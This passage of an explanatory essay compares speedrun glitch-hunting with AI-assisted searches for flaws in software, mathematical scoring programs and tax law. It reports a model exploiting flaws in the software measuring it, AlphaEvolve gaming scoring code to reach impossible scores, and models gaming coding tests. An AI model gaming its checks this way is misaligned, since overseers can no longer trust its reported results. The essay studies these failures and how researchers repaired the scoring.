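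Language models can do at least part of this work. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol found and used flaws in the software meant to measure it. Old console games are harder to read, because players have only the machine code unless someone has reconstructed the source, as David Nagy and others did for *Prince of Persia*. A model with the reconstructed source and an emulator could look for numbers the game doesn't check, write a search script for each suspected flaw and read the results.

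Anyone who claims that a model has found a glitch should be able to provide an input file that reproduces it on a real console or an accurate emulator. Otherwise the time saved could come from an emulator error, as much of it did in eien86's first NES *Prince of Persia* run. A model's description of a plausible bug in the code is even weaker evidence, because the game may never reach the faulty lines with the values needed to trigger the bug. A convincing report would also include the instructions people gave the model, so readers could check whether someone had already suggested the idea.

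### Has the model already read the answer?

Even a working input file wouldn't show that the model had found the glitch independently. Players have explained the glitches of famous games at length on wikis, forums and TASVideos, and language models learn from this kind of text. If a model suggests long-jumping backwards in *Super Mario 64*, the idea probably comes from its training text.

A model may already have something like BadPotato's proposed library of recurring tricks from reading about other games. People also learn this way. Kehne, for example, didn't have to discover that computers store numbers in limited space. A good test should therefore allow general knowledge about glitches but exclude the answer for the game being played.

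A model that knows a lot about a game can't necessarily use that knowledge. The models that made no progress in *Pokémon Emerald* without a harness had almost certainly been trained on guides to it. When Karten and colleagues let their agent consult wikis, it sometimes played worse, because it found contradictory advice or advice for a different version. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a report that Gemini 2.5 Pro expected to need tea at a point where the version of *Pokémon* it was playing required soda.

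Fujinuma and colleagues compared *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a much less famous open-source game of the same type, to estimate how much familiarity helps. The best improvement on the seed was 24.4% in *Pokémon* and 5.9% in *Tuxemon*. Four of the eleven models never reached the first gym in *Tuxemon*. Kimi K3 ranked first in *Pokémon* but could not improve its *Tuxemon* run.

But the two seeds were different. The *Pokémon* seed was Claude Opus 5's online run, in which the player's whole team fainted twice, and Kimi K3 made its largest gain by avoiding one of those defeats. The *Tuxemon* seed followed a scripted route of 105,400 frames and may have had fewer obvious mistakes to remove. The games also differ in their maps, battles and programming. What the models had read could explain some of the gap, but this comparison can't show how much.

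An altered game would be a better test than a different one. Starting from a game whose source code is available, researchers could make three versions:

| Version | What a model could gain from reading about the game |
|---|---|
| The original | The glitch and instructions for using it |
| The same game with the famous glitch repaired | A suggestion that no longer works |
| The famous glitch repaired and a new mistake added elsewhere | General knowledge of glitches, but not this one |

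A model that did well only on the original would probably be relying on memory. If it kept trying the famous glitch in the repaired version after several failures, that would be stronger evidence of this. Success on the version with the new mistake would show that the model could form its own hypothesis, provided it did better than a search script with the same number of test runs. Without that comparison, the model might have found the mistake by chance.

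The added mistake would have to be chosen carefully, because researchers tend to plant bugs that they can easily think of, and a model may have read about thousands like them. Bugs that programmers made by accident would be more realistic, and an unfamiliar commercial game has plenty. But nobody knows in advance what there is to find, so a model's failure would be hard to interpret.

Researchers could avoid this problem by testing models on newly discovered glitches. Fujinuma and colleagues cite a 2026 report of a glitch in *Super Mario Bros.* that players found 40 years after the game came out. Researchers could give the game to a model whose training data ended before the discovery and see whether it proposes the same trick. The model would be familiar with everything else about the game, as the players who found the glitch were. Researchers would have to keep the model off the internet,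 and they couldn't repeat the test on models trained after the glitch became public.

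## What carries over to AI-assisted searches for loopholes outside games?

Speedrunners have spent more than twenty years finding ways through games that the designers never planned. Their record suggests an argument by analogy:

1. In speedrunning, a person with a suspicion and a program that can test it cheaply do better together than either does alone.
2. Software, scoring programs and laws also permit things that their authors didn't intend.
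3. People who work with AI systems should therefore be able to find loopholes there too.

The security expert Bruce Schneier started from computer hacking and reached a similar conclusion. In his 2021 essay *The Coming AI Hackers*, he argues that AI systems could hack a tax code much as people hack computers.

The second premise is easy to accept. Firefox's developers fixed a 20-year-old bug in 2026, and tax lawyers found well-publicised flaws in the large US tax bill of 2017. The first premise and the conclusion need more care.

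### Do people and programs do better together?

Speedrunning supports the first premise less firmly than it seems to. Bobo's script was useless without the idea of a wall jump, but the 1 Key team does not credit a search program, and JaffarPlus found the careful-step glitch without a hint. Nobody has compared people alone, a program alone and both together on the same search.

Mathematicians have come closer to that comparison with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs. A language model rewrites existing programs, and a scoring program that the user supplies selects which versions to keep. Each evolved program usually searches for a mathematical object, such as a tight packing of shapes, within a fixed time, perhaps 100 seconds. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick trials.

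Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) counts 23 small improvements on the best known results and 36 matches, which leaves 8 problems where it fell short. On some problems, the researchers ran the system both with and without a hint:

| Problem | Hint | Result without it | Result with it |
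|---|---|---|---|
| Make a long list of +1s and −1s whose sums along evenly spaced positions stay small | Try a list with a multiplicative pattern | 200 terms | 380 terms (the maximum is 1,160) |
| Find a small set of whole numbers whose differences cover every number from 1 to n | Code for a known construction | Failed to beat the record ratio of 2.6571 | 2.6390 (smaller is better) |
| Find a small Nikodym set in a grid of q² points | A set of a certain size exists | Left out about q log q points | Left out about q^1.5 points |

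For every point of the grid, a Nikodym set must contain a whole line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. If q is 10,201, then q^1.5 is about eleven times q log q, ignoring constants. Like a hunch about wall jumps, the hint indicated only that there was something to find, not how to build the set.

Other results count against the premise. Without hints, AlphaEvolve raised a bound on how many sums a set of whole numbers can have, relative to its differences, from 1.0598 to 1.1219. On another problem, the researchers made the system use their own search method, and they think this made the results worse. Georgiev and colleagues also say that subject experts always got much better results than other users, but they give no figures.

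A person's contribution can therefore help a great deal, but it isn't always necessary and sometimes does harm. The helpful hints in the table came from published mathematics, but someone looking for an unknown loophole has no such source to consult, and their suspicion may be wrong.

### What made the search practical in games

Even a good hunch is of little use if testing it takes a year. Five conditions made testing cheap for TAS makers, and the other domains meet them to different degrees:

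| Condition | Console games | Software | Scoring programs | Tax law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Yes, on an accurate emulator | Usually, but bugs that depend on timing are harder to repeat | Yes, unless scoring involves chance | No, two courts may decide differently |
| Cheap resets | Yes, with savestates | Yes, by restarting a virtual machine | Yes | No, a taxpayer can't undo a lost case |
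| Measurable target | Yes, frames or a value in memory | Partly, because a crash is easy to detect but some flaws cause none | Yes, but the measure may itself be the flaw | Partly, because the tax saved is a number but its legality isn't |
| Cheap checking | Yes, on a console or a second emulator | Mostly, by rerunning a test case | Only if someone has a stricter check | No |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Until the next update | Until the author changes the program | No, legislatures and courts change them |

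### Software

Software is the closest to a game because a test case works much like a speedrun's input file. Anyone with the same version can run the test case and see whether something breaks. In reports from 2025 and 2026, people chose the general target and an automatic test did most of the checking, but the projects differed in how much else people contributed.

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, allowed the least human help. Teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), whose team came second in the August 2025 final, says the rules strictly prohibited human interaction. The organisers chose the software and planted flaws in it, so they had a list of known flaws to check the results against.

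ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reports that the finalists found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Sources give different percentages because they divide by different totals. DARPA's *aixcc results* gives 86% found and 68% patched, which fits ARPA-H's count of 63 challenges. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61%, out of 70 known flaws. The results page describes the 68% as a share of the flaws teams had identified, but 43 out of 54 is 80%.

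The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, which are better evidence of discovery than the planted ones. A year earlier, according to DARPA (2024), the semifinalists found 22 planted flaws but only one real one. The final round cost $359,000 in computing and model fees, or about $152 per successful task.

Nobody gave these systems a hunch during the final, which counts against the idea that a search always needs one. But the teams had up to two years to build their knowledge of software flaws into the systems, much as eien86 spent weeks writing rules for JaffarPlus. The competition had no category for systems with human help, so we can't tell from it how much a person would have added.

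Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for security flaws, has worked both with and without a lead. Google Project Zero (2024) announced Big Sleep's first real-world discovery, a flaw in the database engine SQLite that the developers fixed the day they heard of it. A Google spokesperson quoted in Dataconomy's *google unveils big sleep ai for vulnerability detection* (2025) says the agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and a human expert checks the finding before Google reports it.

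In another case, people supplied the initial suspicion. Google's *A summer of security* credits Big Sleep with finding a critical SQLite flaw using information from the company's threat analysts. The analysts' lead guided the search as a speedrunner's hunch would, but it originated with attackers who, according to Google Cloud, already knew about the flaw and were about to use it.

The largest numbers come from Firefox. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the browser's developers used Anthropic's model to find 271 security bugs and fixed them all in Firefox 150. They rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

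Mozilla's staff use their own judgement and automated signals to choose which files and functions to examine. The model's basic instruction is that this part of the code contains a bug, and that it should find the bug and build a test case. There may be no bug, but the false statement does little harm because the system runs the test case and can dismiss a claim that it fails to reproduce. Mozilla's earlier experiments, in which older models only read the code, produced too many false alarms to be practical.

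The 271 bugs are real faults in the code, but they aren't all working attacks. Mozilla rates a bug's severity as high based on the kind of crash it causes, generally without checking whether an attacker could use the bug. Taking over the browser also usually requires more than one bug.

One of the published bugs occurs when a value exceeds the limit of a 16-bit number, the same kind of limit that produces parallel universes in *Super Mario 64*. Fuzzers had missed the bug for years.

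The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 bugs in Firefox 148, compared with 271 for Mythos. It is hard to say how much of this gain came from the model, because Mozilla also built and improved its own search system between the two rounds, and it credits both changes.

Mozilla also learned from the attempts that failed. Its logs contained many attempts to escape the browser's protections by a route that human researchers had used before. Mozilla had made a change to close that route altogether, and the change stopped all of them. TAS makers rarely publish evidence from failed attempts.

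### Scoring programs

AlphaEvolve keeps whatever raises its score, so it can exploit a gap in the scoring program as readily as it can solve the problem. Tao, one of the four researchers who worked on the 67 problems, writes in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in their code. Language models that game their coding tests exploit the same kind of gap.

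The team first had AlphaEvolve search for a function that makes a certain integral as large as possible. A computer can only approximate most integrals, usually by sampling the function at many points. AlphaEvolve eventually proposed functions so irregular that the approximation was badly wrong and gave impossibly high scores. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, which leave far less room for such errors and had worked on several related problems.

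A problem about triangles in networks shows how a scoring mistake can be easy to make and hard to see. Suppose a network has many points, and a fraction ρ of all possible pairs are linked. The problem is to find the smallest possible fraction t of all triples that form triangles. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 networks, which gave 100 pairs of values (ρ, t). The scoring program joined these pairs with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

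The straight lines were the mistake. Take two networks that really are the best possible:

- at ρ = 1/2, a network with t = 0
- at ρ = 2/3, a network with t = 2/9

Halfway between them, at ρ = 7/12, the straight line gives t = 1/9, or about 0.111. But the true minimum there is about 0.119, so the line passes through values that no network can have. AlphaEvolve chose points that gained as much of this impossible area as it could, and its score was better than the proven optimum.

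The researchers repaired the scoring using two facts about networks. Removing links can't create triangles, and adding links needn't raise the minimum of t by more than three times the increase in ρ. From each point, they drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, and counted only the area under all of the lines. In the example, the lines at ρ = 7/12 have heights of 0.222 and 0.25. The lower one is still above the true minimum, so the new score can't reward impossible values. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct answer.

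Some other repairs were simpler:

- **Polygons.** The task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. At first the program accepted distances that were only roughly equal. The team then divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that squeezing corners together no longer helped. AlphaEvolve found polygons with three such corners but none with four.
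- **Cylinders.** The task was to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited rounding errors by meeting extremely far away, so the team required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of 100.
- **Sign changes.** For a problem about where a function changes sign, the team had a fast scoring program that rounded its numbers and a slow one that used exact fractions. A TAS maker faces the same choice between a fast emulator and an accurate one.

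The triangle problem was easy to diagnose because another mathematician had already proved the right answer, so a better score had to be a mistake. On an open problem, a record might be a discovery or a fault in the scoring, and someone has to examine the object itself to find out which.

A surprising score can also result from a person's mistake. For a problem about polynomials, the researchers believed they knew every value for which an inequality holds, and they used AlphaEvolve to check. The results suggested that the set of values was slightly larger. When the researchers looked at the polynomials AlphaEvolve had used, they realised they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions, that the roots must add up to zero. They proposed two new inequalities, which another mathematician later proved. They would have missed their mistake if they had assumed that every surprising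 score was a cheat.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that used AlphaEvolve, says that people must still design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend, interpret the results and prove them.

### Tax law

Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a system called Shelter Check in 2022. As they explain in *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023), the system would let researchers, the tax authority, Congress and the courts find ways to minimise tax before accountants and lawyers do. They believe it would need models that can reason about tax statutes.

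Testing such a system is expensive. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) presents a dataset of 36 known US strategies. Of these, 29 come from the tax authority's public list of suspect transactions, 4 from court decisions, and 1 from a news release, while the other 2 exploit flaws in the 2017 tax bill. The public descriptions leave out too much to act on, so tax lawyers had to work out the steps. This took at least nine hours per strategy, or at least 324 hours in all. Many of these experts charge over $1,000 an hour, and at that rate the work would cost nearly as much as all the computing in DARPA's final.

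The dataset can test whether a model recognises a strategy, but every strategy in it is already known. A model may have read about the tax authority's list, though the missing steps make prior exposure less of a problem than it is for famous glitches.

A more basic objection is that a tax loophole doesn't exist until a court accepts it. A game carries out whatever its code permits, but a judge can consider what a law was for. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court refused a tax benefit to a company reorganisation that had followed the steps in the statute but had no business purpose. An AI also can't rerun a court case thousands of times to see which arguments work, as it can rerun a game in an emulator.

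Researchers have tried to build part of a simulator. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that turns tax rules into a formal model and runs scenarios through it. It suggests that a larger version could expose unknown avoidance schemes, but this has not yet been shown. Such a model covers the wording of the rules but not how a judge would apply them. It could also contain errors, and a search would exploit those as readily as real loopholes, just as JaffarPlus exploited an emulator error.

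The best reply to the objection is that people who want to close loopholes don't need to be certain that one would work. If a program reports that some combination of rules seems to let a company deduct the same loss twice, a legislator can clarify the wording without waiting for a test case. If the report is wrong, the legislator has wasted some drafting time. A taxpayer who acts on the same report risks losing in court, and can't undo the attempt the way a speedrunner can by reloading a savestate.

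This reply supports using AI to suggest which parts of a statute to examine, but it doesn't solve the problem of checking the results. Mozilla can dismiss a false report by running a test case. A tax office with 10,000 suspected loopholes would need experts to read them, which would take 90,000 hours if each took nine hours. A search of the text would also miss some schemes. The dataset leaves out strategies that depend on uncertainty about an asset's value, because the wording of the statute doesn't create that uncertainty.

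### Who benefits from finding the flaws?

Speedrunners mostly want flaws left in, and Dolphin's developers even changed their emulator to reproduce the rising platforms. A TAS maker can publish an exploit in full because it harms nobody, and it will always work on the same cartridge.

Most people who write software or laws want the opposite, so a discovery can help or hurt them depending on who makes it first. The Next Web reports that, according to the UK's AI Security Institute, the model that found the Firefox bugs can also carry out multi-stage attacks on networks without human help. Anthropic has restricted access to that model. DARPA instead required its finalists to agree to release their systems, which both defenders and attackers can then use.

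Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, says that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He argues that the number of defects is finite and that defenders can now find them all. Software developers do have some advantages. They can search for flaws before a release, which is how Big Sleep found its first one in SQLite, and Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after fixing it.

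The claim that every flaw can be found is much stronger, and speedrunning gives some reason to doubt it. *Super Mario Bros.* is tiny compared with a browser and hasn't changed since 1985, yet players were still finding new glitches in it 40 years later. Firefox changes all the time, so developers can introduce new flaws while removing old ones. Mozilla says it hasn't yet found all the hidden bugs, and it plans to have its system check changes to the code as programmers make them.

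Defenders also benefit only if they repair flaws quickly. The finalists in DARPA's competition took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. Google DeepMind (2025) describes CodeMender, an agent that writes repairs, tests them automatically and passes only the good ones to people for review. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Users who haven't installed an update remain exposed, and a published fix can show attackers where to look.

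Tax law is much slower to repair, because changing a statute takes a vote. Until then, a tax adviser who finds a loophole with AI can use it for clients and has good reason to keep it quiet. Publishing a list of loopholes in an existing law would help other advisers use them until the legislature acted. Searching a bill while it is still a draft carries less risk, because legislators can change the wording before anyone can use a loophole. The two flaws from the 2017 tax bill would make a good first test. Researchers could give the original draft to a model whose training data ended before the bill appeared, and count how many false alarms lawyers had to read before they reached a real flaw.
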